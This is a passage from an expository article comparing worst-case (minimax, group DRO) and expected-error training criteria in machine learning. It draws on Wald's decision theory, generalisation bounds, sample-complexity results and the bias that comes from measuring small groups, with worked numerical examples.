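# Minimax versus typical prediction error: when optimising a worst-case generalisation bound helps and when it hurts

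## Worst-case error, expected error and error bounds

In machine learning, a model is a rule that takes an input, such as a medical scan or a sentence, and returns a prediction. Training picks one rule out of many by comparing predictions with known answers. This gives each rule one error per example, which training summarises as a single number so that it can compare the rules. The usual number is the average. A more cautious choice is the largest error over some stated set of cases, and picking the model whose largest error is smallest is called minimax. The two criteria often pick different models. Researchers usually can't measure the largest error directly, so they prove an upper bound on it and minimise that instead. Lowering the bound may or may not lower the error that a user typically meets.

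### Loss, domains and expected error

A loss function puts a cost on each combination of prediction and true answer. For yes-or-no questions the standard choice is the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For numerical predictions it is often the squared loss,

$$\ell(y', y) = (y' - y)^2,$$

where $y'$ is the prediction and $y$ the truth, so that an error twice as large costs four times as much. Neither is sacred. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the case of a fire alarm: a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, while a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. Put the same alarm in a dearer house and the best prediction strategy may change.

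*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines a domain as a space of inputs, a space of outputs and a probability distribution over them. Two hospitals with different MRI scanners are two domains. Their patients and diagnoses may be similar, but scanner vendor and calibration change the images, so a system trained on one scanner can fail on the other. Researchers tend to call domains "groups" when they are subpopulations of one dataset, and "sources" when they are parts of a training corpus.

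The expected error of a model $f$ on domain $e$ is its loss averaged over all the cases that the domain's distribution $P_e$ could produce:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

If domain $e$ makes up a share $w_e$ of all cases, the overall expected error is

$$R(f) = \sum_e w_e\, R_e(f).$$

A domain with 1% of the cases gets 1% of the weight, however badly the model does there.

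Since nobody knows $P_e$, training works with a sample of $n$ examples and the average loss on them,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default in most of machine learning, chooses the $f$ that makes this smallest. When the sample pools several domains, ERM weights each one in proportion to the number of examples it contributed, as *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) explains. ERM therefore uses each domain's share of the training set as a proxy for its share in deployment.

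### Worst cases over domains and over points

The worst-case error over a set of domains is the largest of the domain averages,

$$R_{\max}(f) = \max_{e} R_e(f),$$

and the minimax model is the one for which this is smallest. No shares $w_e$ appear in the formula. It follows that a limit on $R_{\max}$ also holds for every mixture of the same domains, whatever the proportions, because the expected error on a mixture is a weighted average of the domain errors and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

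One can also take the maximum over single points. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, write this as

$$r_{\mathrm{wc}}(f) = \max_{x} \ell\big(f(x), f^*(x)\big),$$

with $f^*(x)$ the correct answer at input $x$. This is much harsher, since a domain average can be tiny while one case in the domain goes badly wrong. It is also impossible to minimise from observations in general: without further assumptions, any input missing from the data might have any answer. Loukas and colleagues retreat to a middle position. They ask for low average error under every sufficiently diverse distribution over the inputs of interest, where diversity means entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. If the requirement on entropy becomes weaker and weaker, the distributions can pile up on the single worst point, and $r_{\mathrm{wc}}$ comes back as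 the limiting case. For the zero–one loss, and supposing that a learner can reach the same fixed error below one half on any training distribution, they prove that training on evenly spread inputs gives the best guarantee of this kind.

Another way to make the problem manageable is to fix a finite pool of points. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, consider a pool of unlabelled inputs, for instance molecules, of which a laboratory can afford to label only a small number $b$. They look for the set $\mathcal{L}$ of $b$ points that solves

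$$\min_{|\mathcal{L}| = b}\; \max_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m_{\mathcal{L}}(x), y)\,\big|\,x\big],$$

where $m_{\mathcal{L}}$ is the model trained on $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ is the rest of the pool. In words: choose the points to label so that the worst expected error on any remaining point is as small as possible. The labels are unknown before the choice, so nobody can compute this objective. Climaco and Garcke minimise an upper bound on it that grows with the fill distance, the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest selected point.

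### Generalisation bounds

Training error is a poor guide to error on new cases because training selects the model for doing well on the training examples. Seldin illustrates this with the task of predicting whether a student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day from the student's ID number, which carries no information about it. There are $2n$ students, the sample consists of $n$ random draws, and the candidate rules include every possible way of assigning "even" and "odd" to the IDs. One of these rules fits the sample perfectly, so its training error is 0. At least half of the students are outside the sample, and on them the rule can do no better than random guessing, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

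A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error on new data, written in quantities such as training error and sample size. Take $M$ candidate models, losses between 0 and 1, and $n$ independent examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $M$ models satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities is far from its mean. For one fixed model, the probability that the training error understates the expected error by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Summing over the $M$ candidates shows that the probability of this happening for at least one of them is at most $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root.

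With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.02, which is a useful guarantee. With 100 examples it is 0.22. In the birthday task $M$ is $2^{2n}$, and the square root stays above 0.83 however many students there are. The expected error is near 0.30, allowing for repeats in the sample, so the bound is correct but nearly useless. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) calls a bound informative if it is below the largest possible loss. A bound of 1.3 on a zero–one loss is therefore uninformative, because it holds for every model.

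The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Seldin illustrates how this can fail with a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and applied to Twitter. Bounds for a change of domain usually add a term for the distance between the two distributions, and people often minimise this term.

### Two domains and one constant

A small example shows how far the two criteria can pull apart even with no estimation error at all. Domain A supplies 90% of the cases and every case in it has the label 0. Domain B supplies the other 10%, all with the label 1. The model has no way to tell the domains apart and must predict one constant $c$ for everybody. Under squared loss its errors are

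$$R_A(c) = c^2, \qquad R_B(c) = (1-c)^2.$$

The average error is $0.9c^2 + 0.1(1-c)^2$. Its slope is $2c - 0.2$, so it is smallest at $c = 0.1$. There the error is 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B, and the average is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$.

Raising $c$ from 0 increases the error in A and reduces the error in B, so the worst-case error, the larger of the two, is smallest where they are equal, at $c = 0.5$. Both errors and their average are then 0.25. The minimax choice cuts the error in B by more than two thirds but almost triples the average error.

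Which constant does better in deployment depends on the share $q$ of cases that come from B. The average error is $0.01(1-q) + 0.81q = 0.01 + 0.8q$ at $c = 0.1$, and 0.25 for any $q$ at $c = 0.5$. The two are equal at $q = 0.3$, so $c = 0.1$ does better below that share and $c = 0.5$ does better above it.

| Share of B in use | Average error at c = 0.1 | Average error at c = 0.5 | Lowest average error of any constant |
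|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

So the minimax choice gives the lower average error only if B makes up more than 30% of the cases met in use, three times its share in training. The last column also shows that the constant 0.5 is best for exactly one mixture, half A and half B, which is where the best constant's average error is highest. Minimising the worst-case error here amounts to minimising the average error for the least favourable mixture.

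The conflict also depends on the model being too simple to fit both domains. If the input revealed the domain, a model could predict 0 in A and 1 in B, and it would be optimal under both criteria. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) make the same observation about individual training examples in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. When some model has zero loss on every example, the same models minimise the average and the maximum loss. They add that approximate solutions can still differ greatly, because the average loss can be small even when a model fails completely on a few examples.

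### Three ways to miss low typical error

Minimising an upper bound on worst-case error can fail to give low error on typical cases. One reason is that minimising the worst case is a different aim from minimising the average. A tighter bound does not remove this difference, which was present in the example above even though both errors were known exactly. The gap can become absurd when the maximum is taken over single points. If 999 cases have the label 0 and a typist has entered one as 1 by mistake, the best constant for the average is 0.001, and for the worst point it is 0.5. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler concede that a single outlier can make the minimiser of the maximal loss meaningless. They still defend that criterion for data that mix typical and rare situations, where a few rare examples can be enough to learn the rare situation, provided that training continues until the model fits them.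 The difference in aim is why people disagree about which criterion to minimise, and it also underlies the question of whether training on the worst group changes what a large network learns.

A second reason is that the bound may not rise and fall with the quantity it bounds. Suppose one training set has a bound of 0.5 and a true error of 0.4, and another has a bound of 0.6 and a true error of 0.2. Both bounds are valid, but choosing the set with the smaller bound doubles the error. Looseness alone does not cause this problem. If a bound were always ten times the error, it would be useless as a guarantee, but the set with the smallest bound would still have the smallest error. Equilbey measures agreement as the proportion of pairs of choices that the bounding quantity and the error rank in opposite orders. Zero means perfect agreement, and one half means no consistent relation. In Equilbey's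 tests on selecting training points, the quantity in the bound was positively related to the gap it was supposed to control on one collection of images and negatively related to it on another.

The evidence on whether bounds track the test error of neural networks is mixed. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on small pictures of clothing and measured the path norm, a quantity computed from the network's weights that appears in some well-known bounds. Under one common optimiser the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under another, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. The test error barely changed. A different bound in the same study, which depends on how likely random weights are to fit the training data, stayed close to the test error and ranked three image datasets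 correctly by difficulty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a correlation of 0.99 between its bound and the test error of models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But the bound's uncertainty term reached 0.99 only when computed from validation images, which had played no part in training. Computed from the training images, it reached 0.79, the same as plain training error. Some bounds do track the test error, then, but one has to check which. This matters most for rules that select training points by how well they cover a pool, and for methods that match two domains or choose a path of intermediate domains between them. For the domain methods, Loukas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the bounds were of little use for predicting performance on a new domain.

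The remaining difficulty is that the set over which one takes the maximum may not contain the domain met in use. Freni and colleagues prove their general guarantee only for mixtures of the training domains. If the example also had a domain C in which every label is 2, the minimax constant 0.5 would have an error of 2.25 there, far above its 0.25 on A and B, though still below the 3.61 of the constant 0.1. If the labels in C were −1 instead, the minimax constant would again have an error of 2.25, but the constant 0.1 would have an error of 1.21. Outside the set, the minimax choice may therefore be the better or the worse one, and one cannot tell which from the training data.

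Making the set larger can help, but it can also increase the loss. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, take the maximum over all distributions within a chosen radius of the training data, measuring distance by how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In their example, training points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are two candidate models. One has a loss of 1 everywhere. The other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a huge loss $\alpha$ from 1 upwards. ERM always chooses the second, since its loss is 0 on every training point. The minimax rule rejects it only if the radius is large enough for some probability to move to 1 or above. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and 100 training points, a radius of 0.00001 leads to rejection in about 63% of samples, and a radius ten times larger in practically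 all. But if every case in use falls below 1, rejecting the second model raises the loss from 0 to 1. How to choose the set is therefore an empirical question. It arises whenever a model must work on an unseen domain, and also in training language models, where developers weight sources of text without knowing exactly what users will ask.

### Three positions

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about what to minimise. Some would minimise the worst-case error over domains because the mixture of domains met in use is uncertain. Group DRO, for example, is a training method that guards against every mixture of known groups. Others would minimise the expected error, weighting domains by how often they occur, and deal with weak domains through better data and models. Still others share the concern for bad domains but would replace worst-case error with regret, which is a model's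 loss on a domain minus the loss of the best model there, or with a high quantile of the error across domains. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) takes the quantile approach, requiring a model to do well on a new domain with high probability rather than in every conceivable case.

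## The case for minimising the worst case

The usual argument for minimising the largest domain error starts from doubt about the weights used to average error across domains. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests they underwent. Each group's share of the training data reflects how often doctors ordered those tests at the time, and it may change as clinical practice changes. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of these shares in a numerical example with two source domains. As the first source's share of the training data varied from 10% to 90%, the worst-case error of a model fitted to the pooled data changed, while that of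 a group DRO model stayed stable.

Some errors are also hard to add together. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, points out that one kind of wrong decision may cause a death and another only a loss of money. It may then be desirable to limit the risk of the graver error before optimising anything else. This argument supports limits on risk rather than minimax specifically, but the two are closely related because the minimax model keeps the risk in every domain within the lowest common limit that any single model can achieve.

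Fairness is another reason to minimise the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trains a model to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387 show blond men. A model that gets all of these men wrong loses less than one percentage point of average accuracy, so average accuracy gives almost no reason to fix these errors. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes minimising the worst case as min-max fairness, which aims to limit the worst disadvantage of any subpopulation.

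### Wald's game against Nature

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, first outlined the theory behind this position in 1939. In his theory, a statistician faces an unknown distribution $F$ and must choose a rule $\delta$ that turns data into a decision. The risk $r(F,\delta)$ is the rule's expected loss if $F$ is the true distribution, plus any cost of collecting the data. The risk becomes the domain error $R_e(f)$ if we replace $F$ with a domain and $\delta$ with a model, and assume the data are free.

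If the statistician knows how probable each $F$ is, the natural choice is the rule with the smallest average risk under those probabilities. Wald called this rule a Bayes solution, and the probabilities an a priori distribution. He thought that in many problems such a distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. For those problems, he wrote, the minimax rule "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution".

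Wald then read the problem as a game of the kind that John von Neumann had analysed, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nature picks the distribution, the statistician picks the rule, and neither knows the other's choice. The statistician pays Nature the risk. Lecture notes by Kempthorne (2016), *Minimax Procedures*, bring out the structure by letting one side move first. If the statistician commits to a model, Nature can answer with the mixture of domains on which that model is worst. If Nature commits to a mixture with weights $w$, the statistician can answer with the best model for it. Moving second can only help, so

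$$\max_{w}\min_{f}\sum_e w_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\min_{f}\max_{w}\sum_e w_e R_e(f).$$

Von Neumann's theorem states that the two sides are equal when both players have finitely many options and may randomise among them. The weights that attain the maximum on the left are called the least favourable distribution. They define the mixture on which even a statistician who knew the weights would do worst. When the two sides are equal, the minimax model also minimises expected error under these weights. Somebody who minimises the worst case therefore acts as if they were minimising expected error under one particular, pessimistic belief about the mixture.

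A practical way to find minimax solutions is therefore to guess weights for the domains, find the model with the lowest average error under those weights, and check whether its largest domain error equals that average. If it does, the model is minimax, because any other model has an average error at least as high under the same weights, and its worst-case error is at least as large as its average. In the earlier example with domains A and B, equal weights pass this check because the best constant for them, 0.5, has the same error in both domains. With infinitely many possible distributions, a least favourable one may not exist. Wald gave sufficient conditions for one to exist, and Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, showed that a much weaker restriction is enough when the number of possible decisions is finite.

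A coin-tossing problem in Kempthorne's notes makes the price of pessimism visible. The task is to estimate the probability $\theta$ of heads from $n$ tosses, of which $S$ were heads, under squared loss. The obvious estimate $S/n$ has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. The minimax estimate is

$$\frac{S+\tfrac12\sqrt n}{n+\sqrt n},$$

which amounts to adding $\sqrt n$ imaginary tosses, half of them heads. Its risk is $1/\big(4(\sqrt n+1)^2\big)$ whatever $\theta$ may be. The least favourable distribution is a bell-shaped one centred on the fair coin, where tosses are most variable. For 100 tosses the minimax risk is 0.0021 everywhere. The simple proportion has a risk of 0.0025 for a fair coin but only 0.0009 for a coin with $\theta=0.1$, and the minimax estimate wins only if $\theta$ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. As $n$ grows, its advantage at the fair coin fades away and the proportion does better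 everywhere else. The result also depends on the loss. If one divides the squared error by $\theta(1-\theta)$, so that errors count for more when the coin is very biased, the simple proportion is itself minimax.

Wald recognised that the analogy with a game is weakest in treating Nature as an opponent. He wrote that we can hardly suppose Nature wants to make the risk large, although it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The guarantee holds for every mixture, whether or not Nature is hostile. But accepting higher typical error to get that guarantee would be fully justified if Nature were hostile, and might not be if Nature were indifferent.

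### Group DRO

Group DRO applies the minimax rule to known groups. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the data met in use could be any mixture of $m$ groups, so they minimise the largest expected loss over all mixtures. The number of mixtures is infinite, but the problem reduces to a finite one:

$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(f)=\max_{g} R_g(f),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The left side is an average and so cannot exceed the right. It cannot be smaller either, since putting all the weight on the worst group is one of the permitted mixtures. Protecting against every mixture therefore costs nothing beyond protecting the worst single group.

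One could train by always taking a step on whichever group is currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this type unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually, and each round has two parts. It first multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of the group's loss and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. In the version that uses all groups in every round, which Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) write out in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, the two updates for a model with parameters $\theta$ are

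$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \hat R_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q \hat R_h(\theta)}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla \hat R_g(\theta).$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and the step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model parameters change.

We can try this on the two-domain example, starting from the ERM solution $c=0.1$ with the training shares as weights, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and setting $\eta_q=1$ and $\eta_\theta=0.25$. The losses are 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B. Multiplying the weights by the exponentials gives $0.9\,e^{0.01}=0.909$ and $0.1\,e^{0.81}=0.225$, and rescaling gives B a weight of 0.198. The gradient of the weighted loss is $2(c-q_B)$, so with this step size $c$ moves halfway towards $q_B$, to 0.149. Two more rounds give the following.

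| Updates done | Weight of B | Constant c | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.241 | 0.058 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.348 | 0.121 | 0.425 |

Three updates have nearly halved the loss in B, while the average loss over the training mixture has risen from 0.09 to 0.15. After five updates $c$ reaches 0.5, but B's weight is still too high, so $c$ overshoots to about 0.54 before it settles back. The weights end at one half each, which is the least favourable distribution.

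Sagawa and colleagues draw a group at random, take an example from it, change only that group's weight, and then rescale all the weights. The running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training. For convex losses, which form a single bowl as a function of the parameters, they prove that the worst-case loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps.

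With convex losses, minimising an average loss with the right fixed weights gives the minimax model. Such weights exist because they are the least favourable distribution in Wald's theory. But finding them requires solving the minimax problem, and common substitutes, such as weighting each group by the inverse of its size, may not match them. With non-convex losses, which neural networks have, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0. Wald's theory avoids this problem by allowing the statistician to randomise between rules, but a developer who has to deploy one network can't do that.

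### Other sets of distributions

Group DRO requires someone to specify the groups. When nobody can, researchers describe the possible distributions in other ways. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, give the example of a stockkeeper who has seen few periods of high demand but would lose a lot by running out of stock during one. Such periods may well be more or less common than they are in the sample, and no group label marks them in advance.

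A divergence ball contains every distribution $Q$ within a chosen divergence of the training distribution $P$. A divergence compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same cases. With the usual choices $Q$ can make rare cases common, but it cannot add cases that $P$ never produces. Take as divergence the average under $P$ of $(Q/P-1)^2$, and let it be at most $\rho$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

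$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

For small $\rho$ the worst $Q$ usually attains this limit, so minimising the worst case means minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. Sagawa and colleagues similarly note that balls with a radius of order $1/n$ act as a regulariser, which helps to reduce overfitting. They add that larger balls can make training too pessimistic, because they include implausible distributions.

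A related choice is to minimise the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, called the conditional value-at-risk. This average is the highest expected loss under any distribution that raises no case's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Suppose eight cases out of ten have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 0.5 and 0.9. The overall average is 0.22, and the average over the worst fifth is 0.7. No subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the cases can have a higher average loss, even if nobody has identified it, so the criterion appeals to people who worry about hidden groups. The drawback is that the worst fifth may consist largely of mislabelled cases.

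Wasserstein balls allow the cases themselves to move, so they suit inputs that drift, as when a scanner's calibration slowly changes. Suppose that moving a case by a small distance $t$ changes its loss by at most $Lt$. Lee and Raginsky prove that the worst-case loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ then exceeds the expected loss under any distribution in the ball by at most $2L\rho$. If this holds for all candidate models, the minimax model's expected loss is at most $2L\rho$ above that of the best candidate, whichever distribution in the ball is the true one. With $L=1$ and a radius of 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. This supports using small balls, though the guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside them.

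Sets can also be combined. Konti, Shen and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around each group and allow any mixture of distributions from those balls, which covers both changes in the groups' proportions and drift within groups. Guo and colleagues have unlabelled inputs from the target domain, so they keep its input distribution fixed and mix only the sources' distributions of outcomes given the input. This avoids guarding against inputs that the target lacks.

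### How much data k distributions need

Guarding against $k$ domains would be hard to justify if it took $k$ times as much data. Learning theorists study this problem as multi-distribution learning. They measure the richness of a class of yes-or-no models by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best model's error on one distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so treating $k$ distributions as separate problems takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$.

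Zhang and colleagues proved that a total of about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples is enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case error, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower limit. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, $d+k$ is 1,050, almost 98% less than the product $dk$, which is 50,000. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gave nearly the same bound at about the same time. An earlier algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) needed about $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ examples. It reweights the distributions by the same exponential rule as group DRO and outputs a random choice among the models from all rounds.

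The saving arises because the learner trains only a few models and otherwise just tests them. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) illustrates this with a scheme for the case in which one classifier is best on every distribution and the learner may use a different model for each. The scheme trains a model on an even mixture of all $k$ distributions until its average excess error is at most $\varepsilon$. At most half of the distributions can then have an excess error of $2\varepsilon$ or more. The scheme tests the model on each distribution, keeps it for those on which it passes, and repeats with the rest. At least half drop out each round, so 64 distributions need about seven rounds.

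All this assumes that the learner can decide where to collect more examples after seeing earlier results. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, show why that matters with a construction that is roughly this, ignoring constants. Of 100 distributions, 89 need 10 examples each, ten need 100, and one needs 1,000, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With three rounds of collection, it can draw 10 from each, then 100 from each of the 11 that remain unlearned, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds it has to skip one of these steps and needs about 11,000. With one round it must draw 1,000 from every distribution, or 100,000 in total. For $k$ distributions, the full saving requires about $\log k$ rounds when some model is perfect on all of them, and about $\sqrt k$ rounds suffice when no model is.

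Two further results narrow the good news. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is for a randomised model, which picks one of several models by chance for each prediction. If the output must be one fixed model from the class, they prove that some problems need on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples after all. Hanashiro and colleagues find that noisy labels can also remove the advantage. With a constant rate of label noise, a single distribution takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples when the best classifier belongs to the class. For $k$ distributions that share this classifier, the cost is about

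$$\frac d\varepsilon+k\,\min\left\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac d\varepsilon\right\},$$

because the learner must verify each distribution separately, and noise makes a nearly optimal model hard to tell from an optimal one. Take 20 distributions and $\varepsilon=0.01$. With $d=1{,}000$ the formula gives 300,000 examples, against 2,000,000 for separate learning. With $d=50$ it gives 105,000 against 100,000, so sharing saves nothing.

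These results describe the best that any method could do if it could request examples at will. A hospital with 56 patients of some kind usually cannot collect data on another thousand. Group DRO on a fixed dataset can give those 56 more weight, but this adds no information about them.

### Conditions

Minimising the worst case is therefore justified only under certain conditions, as most of its defenders say. The set of distributions must contain the one met in use and little else. Guo and colleagues require the target's outcomes to be a mixture of the sources' outcomes for the same inputs. Sagawa and colleagues rely on prior knowledge of where a model is likely to go wrong. In a collection of sentence pairs, for example, contradictions often contain words such as "never", so they formed groups by crossing the correct answer with the presence of such a word. This put contradictions without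 a negation in their own group. Somebody unaware of the pattern might have grouped the sentences by topic, which would not have protected the examples at risk.

Each group also needs enough data. Training minimises the largest measured loss, and in a small group the measured loss can be far below the loss on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose to minimise

$$\max_g\left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

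where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=1$, a group of 100 receives a surcharge of 0.1 and a group of 10,000 one of 0.01, so at equal measured losses the algorithm works on the smaller group. The expression imitates a generalisation bound, but $C$ is a number that the developer tunes, and nobody has proved that the sum lies above the true error. How far such corrections help large networks, which can fit every training example, is an experimental matter.

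Finally, the groups must be about equally predictable. Konti, Tschand and colleagues note that group DRO compares groups by their absolute losses, which is informative only if the groups can reach similar losses. Suppose that no model can get below 0.30 in one group, because the tests those patients received reveal little about the outcome. Suppose also that better training could reduce another group's loss from 0.25 to 0.05. That improvement would not lower the worst-case loss, which is at least 0.30 either way, so group DRO gives no credit for it.

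## The case for minimising expected error

That last improvement is worth having for somebody who minimises expected error. Cutting one group's loss from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers the average loss by 0.20 times that group's share of the cases, even though the group at 0.30 doesn't improve. If the losses are error rates, the improving group makes up 60% of the cases and the model handles a million cases, it will make 120,000 fewer mistakes.

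If every mistake does the same harm, total harm is the expected error times the number of cases, so minimising expected error minimises total harm. Most of that harm usually comes from common cases because there are so many of them. More serious mistakes can have larger weights in the loss function, as in the fire alarm example. Somebody who thinks a missed tumour is a hundred times worse than a needless biopsy can put that ratio into the loss and still minimise the average. On this view, Wald's remark about deaths and money is a reason to set the weights correctly, and a small group that deserves special protection can also receive a larger weight. Minimax goes much further, since it accepts any increase in the other groups' error, short of making one of them the new worst, for the slightest reduction in the worst group's error.

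Defenders of the worst case answer that an average over past cases is of little use once the proportions of the domains have changed. How serious this objection is depends on how much the proportions can change. In the two-domain example, domain B would have to triple its share before the minimax constant did better. A hospital serving the same district every year can probably rule that out, but a company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals probably can't. An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed across domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 0.25 could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest.

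### Estimating an average and estimating a maximum

A more practical argument is that developers can estimate an average well and a maximum over small groups badly. Suppose that a model's true error rate is 0.20 in every group. Its measured error rate on $n$ independent test cases then has a standard error of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{n}},$$

which is 0.057 for $n=50$ and 0.0057 for $n=5{,}000$. With 50 cases, the measured rate will fall anywhere between about 0.09 and 0.31 in 95% of samples. With 5,000 it will fall between 0.19 and 0.21.

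Taking the largest of several such measurements adds an upward bias, because the group that measures worst tends to be one whose sample overstates its error. If $K$ groups have the same true error, the largest measured error exceeds it by about $\sigma m_K$ on average, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables, about 1.54 for ten groups and 2.51 for a hundred. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same formula for auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it.

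| Number of groups, all with a true error of 0.20 | Expected largest measured error, 50 cases each | Expected largest measured error, 5,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.209 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.214 |

With 5,000 test cases split into 100 groups of 50, the overall error can be measured to within about 0.01, but the worst group's measured error is 0.34 even though no group's true error is that high. Real differences between groups reduce this upward bias but don't remove it. By the formula in *Decision System Engineering*, the bias falls from 0.14 to 0.10 if half of the variance among the measured errors comes from real differences.

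Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in the usual measures of how unequally a model performs across groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups and found that every measure they tried, including the gap between the best and worst group, exaggerated the true differences. A model can therefore look less fair by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands. They also simulated 100 groups of 50 with identical true accuracy and computed 95% intervals for the variance between groups by bootstrapping (redrawing the sample many times). None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true variance of zero, but 99.7% did after a correction for sampling noise.

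They then tested a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The proportion of high earners that the model recognised appeared to differ clearly by race and by age before the correction, but afterwards they could not rule out that it was the same for every group. A developer who acts on the uncorrected figures may make the model less accurate for everybody to remove a disparity that doesn't exist.

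In training, the bias can run in the opposite direction, which is why Sagawa and colleagues adjust the measured loss of small groups upward. In both cases the maximum depends heavily on the groups with the least data. Defenders of minimax can fairly reply that averaging doesn't provide the missing information, because an average is precise only insofar as it hardly depends on the small groups. The objection is also much weaker if every group has thousands of cases, as the last column of the table shows.

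### Classification error over a divergence ball

Optimising for the worst case may also give the same result as minimising expected error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for classifiers under zero–one loss, when the set of distributions is a divergence ball around the training distribution.

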